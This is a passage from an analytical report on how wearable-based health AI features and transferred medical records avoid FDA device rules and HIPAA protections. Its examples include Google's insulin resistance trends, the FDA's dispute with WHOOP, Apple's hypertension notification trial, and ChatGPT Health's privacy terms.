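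Google's results include no score for a model that used only watch data. The 0.70 comes from a model that also used demographics, including BMI, which is one of the best predictors of insulin resistance. The study's preprint, *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers* (2025), lists a model that used only age and BMI but omits its score, which is the one needed to judge how much the watch adds. Resting heart rate was among the model's most important inputs, but this shows only that the model relied on it. The model might have predicted as well from its other inputs if the researchers had left heart rate out.

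According to Science News' *Smartwatch data can be used to assess early diabetes risk*, the model in the version published in *Nature* in March 2026 could tell people with and without insulin resistance apart about 76 percent of the time from blood tests and basic health data, and roughly 88 percent of the time with watch data added. If these are AUROC values, as they appear to be, the watch data adds 0.12. The 88 percent is also well above the earlier 0.80 for the full combination, so Google had probably improved the model or was testing it on different people. The clinical and demographic data were still the strongest inputs.

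These figures don't show how much the watch data improves predictions based only on age and BMI. WEAR-ME is also a poor example of regulatory arbitrage. Its best models need blood tests, and the company could train them only because volunteers had agreed to supply the results.

### From a ranking to one person

AUROC measures how well a model ranks people with a condition above people without it. A person warned by a watch wants to know how likely the warning is to be right, which also depends on how common the condition is among the watch's users.

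If 1,000 people use the full WEAR-ME model and 250 of them are insulin resistant, a sensitivity of 76 percent means the model flags 190 of the 250. A specificity of 84 percent means it also wrongly flags 120 of the other 750. Of the 310 people flagged, 190 are insulin resistant, or 61 percent.

The same model does worse among users who are healthier to begin with, and better where the condition is common:

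| Insulin resistant, per 1,000 users | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 144 | 35% |
| 250 | 190 | 120 | 61% |
| 400 | 304 | 96 | 76% |

At 10 percent prevalence, nearly two in three warnings are wrong, even with the same model. By Bayes' rule, a warning multiplies the odds by 0.76 / 0.16 = 4.75, so starting odds of 1 to 9 become about 0.53 to 1, or a 35 percent chance that the warning is right. Science News gives a range of 20 to 40 percent for American adults, so the two lower rows are plausible nationally. The top row may suit an app whose users are mostly young and fit.

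At 25 percent prevalence, the model also misses 60 of the 250 insulin-resistant users, who may be falsely reassured. A user who gets no warning has a 91 percent chance of not being insulin resistant, compared with 75 percent before the test.

Google reports better sensitivity for people at high risk, up to 93 percent for volunteers who were both obese and sedentary. High sensitivity is easier to reach in a group where most people have the condition, because a model can reach it by flagging nearly everyone. The 95 percent specificity for the same group is an adjusted figure that concentrates on people who are truly insulin sensitive, so it can't be compared with the 84 percent specificity for the whole study.

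A false warning matters little if an insulin test follows, but trouble is more likely if nobody checks. Google tested SensorFM inside an AI health coach that wrote summaries for 31 people, sometimes using the model's predictions and sometimes the real measurements. Clinicians rated the two kinds of summary about equally without knowing which was which. With only 31 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference, and the clinicians were judging the quality of the written advice. Still, advice based on a wrong prediction can evidently look sound, even to a clinician.

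### What the volunteers agreed to

Four of the five large datasets come from people who agreed to take part in research on a company's or university's terms. The fifth, used for StepFM, comes from a public survey.

| Model or study | People | Who holds the data | What participants agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFM | About 14,000 | US government, which publishes it | Taking part in a national health survey |
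| Apple's behaviour model | 162,000 | Apple, which sponsors the study with the American Heart Association and Brigham and Women's Hospital | Joining a heart and movement study, with control over which types of data they share |
| OpenMHC | 11,894 | Stanford University | Sharing de-identified data with qualified researchers worldwide |
| WEAR-ME | 1,165 | Google | Sharing watch data, blood results and questionnaires, with a separate HIPAA authorisation |
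| SensorFM | 5 million for pretraining | Google | Use of their data for health and wellness research |

In two of these studies, the terms of consent limited what researchers could share. Stanford let people choose between sharing with Stanford alone and sharing with researchers everywhere. The university may pass on the data of only 11,894 of the 16,993 people in its full dataset. Apple's researchers did not release their trained model to outsiders because of the terms participants had agreed to.

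The SensorFM group included five million people, and few companies other than the largest device makers could ask that many customers for several weeks of readings each. A smaller developer would have to start from the government survey or from a public dataset such as OpenMHC, which qualified researchers can download free after accepting a data use agreement.

### Missing people and missing diagnoses

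People who volunteer for phone studies differ from the general population. The median OpenMHC participant was 39, 77 percent of participants were male, and most of those who gave their ethnicity were white. Half of all participants contributed less than about a week of data. Apple's volunteers all owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch, and Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that women, older adults and ethnic minorities are underrepresented. A model can rank the people in such a group well and still fail on poorer or older people, who are also more likely to be ill.

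Most of these datasets each rely on a single manufacturer's devices. Apple's researchers say they cannot tell how their model would perform on data from other brands, and WEAR-ME used only Google's Fitbit and Pixel devices, including for its separate group of 72. StepFM is a partial exception because it still outperformed the other models on the waist-sensor survey.

Many of the labels are people's own reports. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes will truthfully tick "no" on a questionnaire and count as healthy in the data, so the model partly learns to predict who has seen a doctor. OpenMHC's labels record when a person answered the survey, not when the illness began, and Schuetz and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as diagnosis or screening. WEAR-ME avoids the problem of self-reports by using blood tests, but its measure, HOMA-IR, only estimates insulin resistance.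 The most accurate method infuses insulin under supervision, which is too invasive for a study of this size.

The model may also be detecting treatment rather than disease. Apple's model was especially good at identifying people who take beta blockers, probably because these drugs slow the heart and the watch recorded the slower rate all day. This prediction doesn't help catch disease early, since the patient already has a prescription. It still threatens privacy, because anyone who holds the watch data could infer that the person may have a heart condition.

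None of these studies followed people for years to see whether a warning came before the disease. Apple did not intend its model to forecast disease, and Google lists tracking participants over time as future work.

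## When does a fitness product need approval as a medical device?

In the US, a company does not need the FDA's permission to sell a watch that estimates diabetes risk, provided it describes the watch in the right way. Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, which is what the maker says or shows it is for. A product is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. The definition does not mention accuracy or training data, so two watches with the same sensor and model can differ in legal status.

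The FDA doesn't have to accept the company's description of its product's intended use. It can also consider the product's design and how the company distributes it.

Only the riskiest devices need FDA approval in the strict sense. Wearable features usually go through clearance instead, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. Device makers must also run a quality system and report injuries.

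In 2016 Congress removed software from the device definition if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA goes further in *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version, and states that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even if some of them are technically devices. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, has to be surgically implanted, or uses something like a laser that could hurt people without specific controls.

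Much then depends on wording. A company may claim that its app promotes a healthy weight, but not that it treats obesity. It may mention a disease if it keeps to a set formula, for example that tracking sleep, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help reduce the risk" of type 2 diabetes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), a briefing for Congress, apps that make such disease claims are among those the FDA could regulate but chooses not to. The agency could reverse that choice without a new law.

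A developer trying to avoid medical device approval can keep the same data, sensor and model and change only how the product is described, whereas avoiding HIPAA requires finding different data or changing the data's legal status.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

By May 2025, the fitness band maker WHOOP was offering Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP told the FDA that this was a wellness feature. The FDA disagreed and, in its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, told the company that it was selling an unauthorised medical device.

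The FDA's main argument was that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a disclaimer can't change its purpose. The agency pointed out that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices although their labels never mentioned hypertension (high blood pressure). It also objected to WHOOP's presentation, including a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange and a promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights". It cited evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

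The FDA added that the feature would not be low risk even if WHOOP's purpose were purely wellness. A person with hypertension who gets falsely low readings at home may feel reassured. If a doctor then measures a high value, both may attribute it to nervousness in the clinic, which could delay or prevent treatment.

Karow (2026), a consultant to device companies, objects in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the "inherently associated" argument would cover too many products. Weight is associated with diagnosing obesity in the same way, yet anyone can buy bathroom scales without FDA oversight. Karow thinks the argument would have left nothing in the exemption that Congress created, but also finds WHOOP's position weak. Users had to calibrate the feature with a blood pressure cuff, which is itself a medical device, and WHOOP sold the feature only in its most expensive subscription, next to features the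 FDA had cleared.

WHOOP refused to switch off its blood pressure feature, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. It also took its case to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA. Kennedy wanted every American to use a wearable within four years, a goal that the FDA Law Blog's *HHS Divided* (2025) found hard to reconcile with the agency's conduct. On 16 September, the FDA's *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) advised the public against all unauthorised blood pressure features on watches and rings, and stated that such features fell outside the agency's wellness policy.

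Less than four months later, on 6 January 2026, the FDA changed course.

### The conditions in the 2026 guidance

The new guidance covers products that use non-invasive sensing, such as light shone through the skin, to estimate measurements like blood pressure, blood glucose, blood oxygen or variation in heart rate. The FDA may treat them as wellness products if they meet six conditions:

- The product does not pierce the skin and is not an implant.
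- Its technology poses no risk that would need specific regulatory controls.
- The maker does not intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease.
- The maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
- Its claims, functions and outputs do not prompt or guide specific clinical action.
- If it shows values that look like clinical ones, the maker has validated them, for example through its own testing or peer-reviewed studies.

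A product that meets these conditions may show values, ranges and trends. It loses its wellness status if the label, the advertising or the app refers to a specific disease or a diagnostic threshold, or claims clinical accuracy. The app may tell a user that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a medical condition or call the reading abnormal.

In the FDA's examples, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure qualifies as a general wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values. A glucose sensor for people who want to see how they respond to food does not qualify, because its tiny needles pierce the skin.

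The new policy reversed the FDA's approach to blood pressure, and the law firm Covington describes it as a "course correction". It may also help makers of glucose sensors. The FDA had earlier warned, in *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose*, that it had not authorised any watch or ring to estimate glucose on its own. Under the new policy, a non-invasive device of this kind might not need authorisation if its maker can validate the numbers and makes only wellness claims.

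A maker can satisfy the validation condition with its own tests, and the FDA does not intend to examine these products before they go on sale. The agency also warns that inclusion in the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. Covington points out that a company must validate clinical-looking values but may not advertise clinical accuracy. A careful company therefore has trouble telling buyers that its numbers are better than a careless competitor's.

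*FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance*, by the law firm Cooley, also finds the policy inconsistent, because it still permits claims that a product helps people live well with a chronic disease but bars sensor products from naming one. Commenters might have caught this, but the FDA issued the document as final without first asking for public comment.

WHOOP's dispute with the FDA ended on 17 June 2026. The FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it would not enforce device requirements against Blood Pressure Insights "as modified", citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling. WHOOP described the changes as "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. The letter contains no finding about whether the estimates are accurate. In SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for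 BPI feature*, WHOOP says that it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked it against clinical readings, and that the FDA never questioned its accuracy.

### Google's Health Guardian

On 12 August 2026, Google announced Health Guardian, a set of health features for its Pixel Watch and Fitbit Air. Three of the features went live on the watches on 24 September: insulin resistance trends, blood pressure trends, and a measure of breathing quality during sleep.

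Of the products on sale, the insulin resistance feature is the closest to the step-count model and related models. It uses signals such as resting heart rate, sleep, skin temperature and physical activity, according to pharmaphorum's *Google adds insulin resistance tracker to wearables*. Once a month, the app shows whether the user's estimated insulin resistance is trending high. Google pretrained the underlying model, like SensorFM, on more than a trillion minutes of data from 5 million opted-in users, according to *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026).

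Thng, who manages the product, cites a *Nature* article as evidence of the product's accuracy. The article reports on the WEAR-ME study, whose best scores don't apply to the watch feature because they depended on blood tests.

The blood pressure feature uses a separate model, which Google pretrained on billions of minutes of heart and movement data. Unlike WHOOP's feature, it needs no cuff or calibration. Thng writes that Google validated it on a diverse range of people, but the announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity, so a user can't work out how often it misses high blood pressure.

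Google's notes describe all three features as intended for general wellness and information. They state that the insulin resistance feature is "not a prescreener for diabetes" and that the blood pressure feature is not a prescreener for hypertension, and they warn users not to change their medication because of either. In Japan and Mexico, Google calls insulin resistance trends "metabolic stress trends" and blood pressure trends "vascular stress". The announcement doesn't explain why the names differ.

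Most of this fits the FDA's conditions. The sensors don't pierce the skin, the app shows monthly trends instead of clinical readings, and it advises users to change habits, check with a home monitor or talk to a professional. But a wellness product may not refer to a clinical condition, and it's less clear whether "insulin resistance" counts as one. The FDA doesn't include insulin resistance among its example measurements.

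Mehta's (2026) headline, *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, is almost exactly the claim that Google disclaims in its notes. In 2025 the FDA would probably have counted such a misunderstanding against Google, since it cited users' behaviour against WHOOP. Under the 2026 guidance, a product's status depends much more on what its maker writes and builds.

### What Apple had to show

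Apple obtained clearance for a similar feature in September 2025. Its Hypertension Notification Feature analyzes 30 days of data from the watch's pulse sensor and alerts users whose data look like those of people with hypertension, but never shows a blood pressure value. The FDA (2025) found it substantially equivalent to software that helps clinicians spot a heart muscle disease in electrocardiograms.

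Apple and Google trained their models in much the same way. Apple pretrained a model on unlabelled pulse data from 86,000 people, then fitted a linear model on top using blood pressure readings from about 9,800 people. The legal difference is that Apple claims to identify possible hypertension.

To support that claim, Apple enrolled 2,229 people who had never been diagnosed with hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home twice a day with an FDA-cleared cuff. Of the 1,863 people who provided enough data, 585 had hypertension, and the watch alerted 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2 percent. It sent no alert to 92.3 percent of the people without hypertension. Sensitivity was 53.7 percent for the more serious stage 2 and 29.6 percent for stage 1 (Apple, 2025).

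Clearance therefore doesn't mean that a feature catches most cases. Japan's device regulator, the PMDA, reports nearly identical results for a notification feature tested on Apple Watch wearers. The preset goals for that test were 30 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, so a product could meet them and still miss seven in ten people with the condition.

False alerts also build up over time, probably because each new 30-day period is another chance for a mistake. In a two-year study with six such periods, specificity was 86.4 percent among 187 people without hypertension. Most of those who received a false alert got it in the first month.

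Because Apple published its error rates, other researchers could work out what an alert means. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 0.412 / 0.077, or about 5.4, and a month without one multiplies them by about 0.64. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) describes an analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* that applied Apple's results to national survey data on adults unaware of having hypertension:

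| Group | Chance of hypertension before | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |

A person over 60 who gets no alert still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension. Apple's label states that the absence of a notification does not mean the absence of hypertension. In Apple's trial, the feature missed more cases among people under 60 and gave them fewer false alerts than older people.

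Clearance also limits how Apple can change the product later. The FDA agreed in advance that Apple can make certain changes without a new application, such as retraining the model or adding demographic data as an input, if tests show the new version performs no worse than the original. A wellness company, by contrast, can replace its model at any time.

### Early warning or softer words?

One argument for light regulation is that many people don't know they are ill. About half of adults with hypertension worldwide are unaware of it, according to Apple, because it rarely causes symptoms and one reading at a clinic can miss it. A watch works in the background, so it can reach someone who hasn't seen a doctor in years. If every such feature needed a trial of 2,000 people, smaller companies might not build them. Adam Bress, the *JAMA* paper's senior author, thinks the alerts are good if they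 get people to have their blood pressure measured with a cuff.

Karow makes a similar point about wellness estimates, asking what harm there is in a person with hypertension wanting a rough idea of their blood pressure when they will probably get a proper test next. The answer depends largely on whether people do get tested. The *JAMA* researchers worry that people who get no alert will skip a screening they would otherwise have had, which is close to the harm the FDA described in its letter to WHOOP. Nobody has yet measured how often people follow an estimate with a proper test, or how often they skip a screening because they got no alert.

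The early-warning argument is stronger for blood pressure than for insulin resistance. A user who sees a rising blood pressure trend can check it at home with a cheap cuff. Checking for insulin resistance takes a laboratory test, so a worried user has to persuade a doctor to order one, and a falsely reassured user has no easy way to find out. The watches also don't reach everyone who lacks a doctor, because they cost money and Fitbit Air users need a paid subscription to see these trends.

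Critics can fairly say that the wellness route lets companies sell a medical idea in softer words. Google tells people in its post that they can "catch fluctuations in your insulin resistance early", and in its notes that the feature does not screen for diabetes. Both statements can be true, but a user who acts on the first is using the watch for something very like screening. Google's features may be at least as accurate as Apple's, but the wellness policy doesn't require Google to publish the figures that would settle the matter. Apple's figures are public, and they are poor enough that users can see why they shouldn't rely on the absence of an alert.

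Accurate features could also cause harm. In *The Google Pixel Watch 5's Insulin Resistance Trends*, TechRadar's reviewer worries that healthy users will become obsessed with another number, but credits Google with showing monthly trends instead of a live graph.

### The gap around AI

The Congressional Research Service says the 2026 guidance covers wearables but "does not specifically address AI-enabled products". Developers can't always tell whether the wellness policy covers software that analyses data from a wearable, and it is even less clear how the policy applies to generative AI, such as a wellness chatbot. Covington also points out this gap, although the FDA had presented the revision as a step on AI. Covington thinks the guidance may still help developers indirectly, since an AI tool that gives dietary advice based on a glucose sensor's data could arguably count as a wellness product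 even though the sensor doesn't.

Health Guardian already raises the question of whether a fitness product needs approval as a medical device. Google offers subscribers a chatbot, Google Health Coach, that explains their results and suggests changes to their habits. The FDA's conditions suit labels and screens that a company writes once and can check before release, but a chatbot writes new text for each user. If a user asks whether a high insulin resistance trend means diabetes, the chatbot could name a disease in its reply.

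Pretrained models also pose a problem because a company can adapt one model to many conditions. The FDA looks at the purposes the maker expresses through its words or product design. Under this policy, a company that shows customers only one wellness trend does not have to disclose what else its model could predict from the same data.

### The same features in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, whether a product is a medical device also depends on the maker's intended purpose, as shown by its label, instructions, advertising and clinical documents. The EU definition is broader than the US one in that it expressly includes predicting disease, but the regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. In most cases, an independent body must check software that informs diagnosis or treatment before the maker can apply the CE mark, which declares that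 a product meets EU rules. A monthly "metabolic stress" trend could therefore avoid device rules in the EU for much the same reason as in the US, while an alert for possible hypertension could not.

Google's emergency features show that a company may take different regulatory routes for different functions of one watch. Health Guardian includes Breathing Emergency Detection, which can call an ambulance if the wearer's blood oxygen falls dangerously low and the wearer doesn't respond. Thng reports that this feature has a CE mark and is available in some European countries, but that the FDA has neither cleared nor evaluated it. According to *FDA clears loss-of-pulse detection on Google Pixel Watch 3* (Boyle, 2025), Google's older loss-of-pulse feature was on sale in the UK and the EU before the FDA cleared it in February 2025.

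## How do medical records leave the rules that protect them?

A developer can often get medical records without HIPAA applying, because the law protects health information only while it identifies someone and is held by certain organisations. A hospital can remove identifying details before sharing records, or a patient can send their record to a company that HIPAA doesn't cover. The diagnoses, blood tests and prescriptions stay the same, but HIPAA no longer limits what the new holder does with them.

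### Removing the identifiers

HIPAA's privacy rule gives a hospital two ways to de-identify records. One, called Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 types of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. They include names, phone and fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, record and account numbers, licence plates, device serial numbers, web and IP addresses, fingerprints, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital may keep only the year of a date, and must group all ages over 89 into one category. It may keep the patient's state, and also the first three digits of the postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover.

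The alternative, Expert Determination, relies on a statistician's judgement. The expert must conclude that the risk of a recipient identifying a patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the records with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small". This method can preserve exact dates, which help a model learn how quickly one event follows another.

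A hospital can de-identify patients' records and sell them or license them for AI training without the patients' consent. HIPAA counts de-identification as part of a hospital's ordinary operations, and the de-identified records are no longer protected health information. To sell identifiable records, the hospital would generally need each patient's authorisation. HIPAA doesn't bind the buyer of de-identified records or forbid the buyer to work out who the patients are. Contracts often forbid this, and California bans it in most circumstances.

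### Can someone put the names back?

In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Safe Harbor removes most of that detail, which makes simple matching much harder. In a test for the US government's health technology office, published in 2011, researchers tried to match 15,000 Safe Harbor records against commercial data about named people and correctly identified two patients.

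That test relied on demographic details, but someone who also knows a few medical facts can identify a person's record much more easily. Suppose a postcode area has 20,000 people, spread evenly over 90 birth years and two sexes. About 111 people share any given birth year and sex. If a colleague knows three further facts about one of them, such as a broken wrist or an asthma prescription, and each is independently true of one person in ten, the expected number of others who match is about 111 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. If the colleague also knows that this person's record is in the dataset, a record that matches is probably the right one.

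Activity data can also link records to people. In 2018, Na, Aswani and colleagues used activity readings and demographic details from an older round of the US health survey behind StepFM to match about 95 percent of some 4,700 adults to the right records. An attacker would need a second set of activity data with names attached, which an employer's fitness programme might have. Language models probably make matching easier too, since they can infer where people live from passing remarks, and doctors' notes contain many such remarks.

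Patients have little recourse if they suspect that a company could identify them. The University of Chicago gave Google patient records that still contained dates of care and free-text notes, for use in AI research. A former patient sued, arguing that Google could match the dates to the location data it held on phone users. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2023 because the patient had not shown actual or imminent harm, such as an attempt by Google to identify him. HIPAA itself gives patients no right to sue.

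Re-identification harms particular people, but developers can train capable models on these records without it. Epic, which makes record software for many large US hospitals, pools de-identified records from participating health systems in a database called Cosmos. In 2025, Epic and its research partners described models trained on Cosmos records from 118 million patients, covering 115 billion medical events such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The models learn to predict the next event in a patient's history, as a language model predicts the next word. Without fine-tuning, they generally matched or beat models built for each of 78 medical prediction tasks.

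Epic's training set, unlike Apple's and Google's wearable studies, did not require patients' permission. A developer that can license de-identified records therefore has little reason to train on step counts instead, although it may still need step counts when it applies the model to customers whose records it lacks.

### When patients move their own records

HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of their records. Until recently, patients often had to fill in paper forms or download the records from a hospital's website. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made transfers much easier, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* explains. The Act penalises "information blocking", meaning unreasonable interference with access to electronic health information, and requires standard software interfaces through which an app can request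 a record. A patient picks a hospital in the app, logs in and approves the request, and the hospital's system sends the data.

Hospitals can't easily refuse when a patient asks to access their records through an app. According to The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, regulators treat refusal as a HIPAA violation unless the hospital can show that connecting to the app would endanger its systems. An app's weak privacy policy is evidently not a sufficient reason to refuse.

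HIPAA usually doesn't cover a phone app's copy of a medical record, or a glucose reading typed into the app, unless the app works on behalf of a hospital or insurer. State privacy laws and the FTC's powers may still apply, depending on where the patient lives and what the record contains. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says patients may not know which protections they give up by transferring their records. Records can also contain facts, such as a mother's breast cancer, about relatives who never agreed to the transfer.

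When a patient moves a record to a company, the transfer fits Terry's definition of arbitrage only loosely. The patient chooses to move the record, usually to get some use out of it, and the company may have no interest in avoiding HIPAA. The transfer is closer to a scoping dodge, because the company ends up with a hospital's data while HIPAA still covers only the hospital.

### The November 2026 rule

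HHS has now made this kind of transfer an explicit part of the right of access. Its final rule, published on 19 November 2026, takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Organisations then have 180 days, until mid-July, to comply.

The final HIPAA Privacy Rule defines a "personal health application" as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that hospitals must answer access requests within 15 calendar days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension, and that transfers to these apps are free.

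An earlier court decision limited patients' power to make a hospital send records to a third party, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Under the new HIPAA rule, delivery to a personal health app instead counts as the patient's own access, provided the hospital can readily produce the record in that form. Kristen Valdes, who runs the record-connection company b.well, calls this a "first party request", according to Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026).

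HHS can set a deadline for hospitals to send the record, but its authority under HIPAA does not extend to what a personal health app does with the record.

### ChatGPT Health and its rivals

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and opened it to US adults on 23 July, under the name Health in ChatGPT. Users can connect Apple Health, the laboratory-testing service Function Health, the clinic chain One Medical, and hospitals that use record systems from Epic or Oracle. ChatGPT uses the records to explain a test result, prepare questions for a doctor or suggest exercise after an injury. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The 300 million figure includes people who have not connected any records.

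In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a separate space within ChatGPT and promised not to train the company's foundation models on conversations held there. More than 70 percent of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. The July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), promised not to train on the records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's general settings.

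The current terms are weaker. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, still rules out using data synced from connected accounts to train foundation models or target adverts. But it allows the company to improve its models using conversations that refer to the data and "content derived from it". OpenAI says this is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. Users can turn this off.

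In practice, a conversation about a medical record differs little from the record itself. If a user asks what a high blood sugar result means, the reply will probably repeat the result and may name the condition. Such conversations also pair what a person writes with a diagnosis from a medical record. Models that infer illness from ordinary text need true diagnoses to train on, and these are scarce, so the conversations would be valuable to anyone building such a model. OpenAI has not announced any such purpose, and its notice rules out selling personal data.

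Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, introduced similar connections in January. Paying US subscribers could link medical records through a company called HealthEx and laboratory results through Function Health, according to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026). Anthropic later added a connection to Apple Health. It promised not to train on the health data, according to MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026). HIT Consultant (2026) reported that Claude would not keep data from the integrations in its long-term memory.

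Makers of wearables want medical records too. Axios' *The perils of connecting wearables with medical records* reports that WHOOP announced a plan to bring them into its app through HealthEx, a few weeks after the smart ring maker Oura announced a similar plan. A wearables company that holds these records would have sensor readings and diagnoses for the same people, the combination Apple and Google ran research studies to collect. Whether it could train AI on this data depends mostly on its own terms and on state law.

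### Who could hold a company to its promise?

When ChatGPT Health was announced, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, warned that OpenAI could change its terms at any time. The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* quotes her saying that the company is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises". The November change supports her warning about the terms, although laws also constrain the company.

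The FTC is the most obvious enforcer if a company breaks its promise, but it would have more trouble pursuing a company that openly changes its promise and then follows the new one. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly changing terms to allow AI training on data people had already handed over could be unfair or deceptive. OpenAI's November notice does not address conversations held under the July promise, so using those conversations would be the most likely cause of a dispute.

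The FTC also has the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies outside HIPAA to tell users and the agency about breaches of users' health records. The FTC's *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) interprets the rule to cover apps that can draw on several sources, such as a user's typing and a fitness tracker. It also counts any disclosure the user didn't authorise as a breach, even if no hacker was involved. Under that interpretation, the rule probably covers an assistant connected to hospitals and Apple Health.

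The FTC had never enforced the rule when it made that statement. It brought its first case in 2023, accusing the drug discount company GoodRx of sharing users' health information with advertisers such as Facebook. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty. The rule still would not prevent a company from training its own models on conversations if the company's terms allow it.

State laws could offer more protection. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the uploaded information may be consumer health data under laws in Washington and Nevada. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that some newer state laws limit companies to the data they need to provide a service. If courts read "need" narrowly, these laws could prohibit training on uploaded records even when a company's terms allow it.

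### When the company changes hands

Medical records can also change hands when the company holding them is sold, even if it has kept its promises. HIPAA lets a hospital transfer identifiable records to a buyer without asking patients if HIPAA covers the buyer or will after the sale, so the records stay protected. But a consumer app's records transfer under the app's privacy policy and any applicable state law. OpenAI's privacy notice, for example, allows it to disclose personal data in connection with a business transaction.

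The bankruptcy of 23andMe, which sold DNA tests directly to the public, shows how this can work. The company had more than 15 million customers when it sought court protection in March 2025, and its privacy policy warned that their information could be sold in a bankruptcy. If a company's policy forbids such a transfer, US bankruptcy law requires the court to appoint an ombudsman to examine the effect on customers before it can approve a sale that breaks the policy. The court appointed one for 23andMe even though its policy had warned of a sale. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent.

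The drug company Regeneron initially won the auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and the judge approved that sale in June 2025. The non-profit agreed to honour the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data. Customers could leave before the sale, but the non-profit received the data of those who did nothing. Deleting a person's data can't remove what relatives' DNA reveals about them, or what a model has already learned from the data.

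A company that buys a consumer assistant holding medical records could also inherit years of users' diagnoses and conversations, along with the right to change the terms for data it collects later.

### Should records move more easily?

Valdes, whose company b.well supplied the record connections for ChatGPT Health, has a business interest in easier transfers. Her daughter has a rare disease and sees specialists in several states, and Valdes has had to use more than 40 patient portals. She says that systems once failed to share a warning against a treatment for her daughter. No hospital had the whole record, and HIPAA's protection of each part did not help. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, is "convinced" that the new rule will improve data sharing and care coordination.

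Making records easier to move also gives patients control that hospitals have sometimes withheld. People can already type their symptoms into a chatbot, and one that can see their prescriptions should be less likely to miss something important. But better information doesn't guarantee good advice. A Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that its dangerous recommendations delayed treatment for a blood clot in his lung. OpenAI says its latest models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99 percent of the time in its own tests.

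Research is a separate justification for using de-identified records without asking patients. If hospitals had to ask every patient, those who agreed would probably differ from those who refused or never replied, as the volunteers in the wearable studies differed from the general population. Models trained only on the records of patients who agreed might work badly for everyone else.

Hospitals argue that patients don't understand the protections they lose when they send a record to an app. Mari Savickis, who represents hospital technology executives, told Axios that all health data should have the same protection "regardless of who holds it". Hospitals may also benefit when patients struggle to take their records elsewhere, but that does not make their argument wrong.

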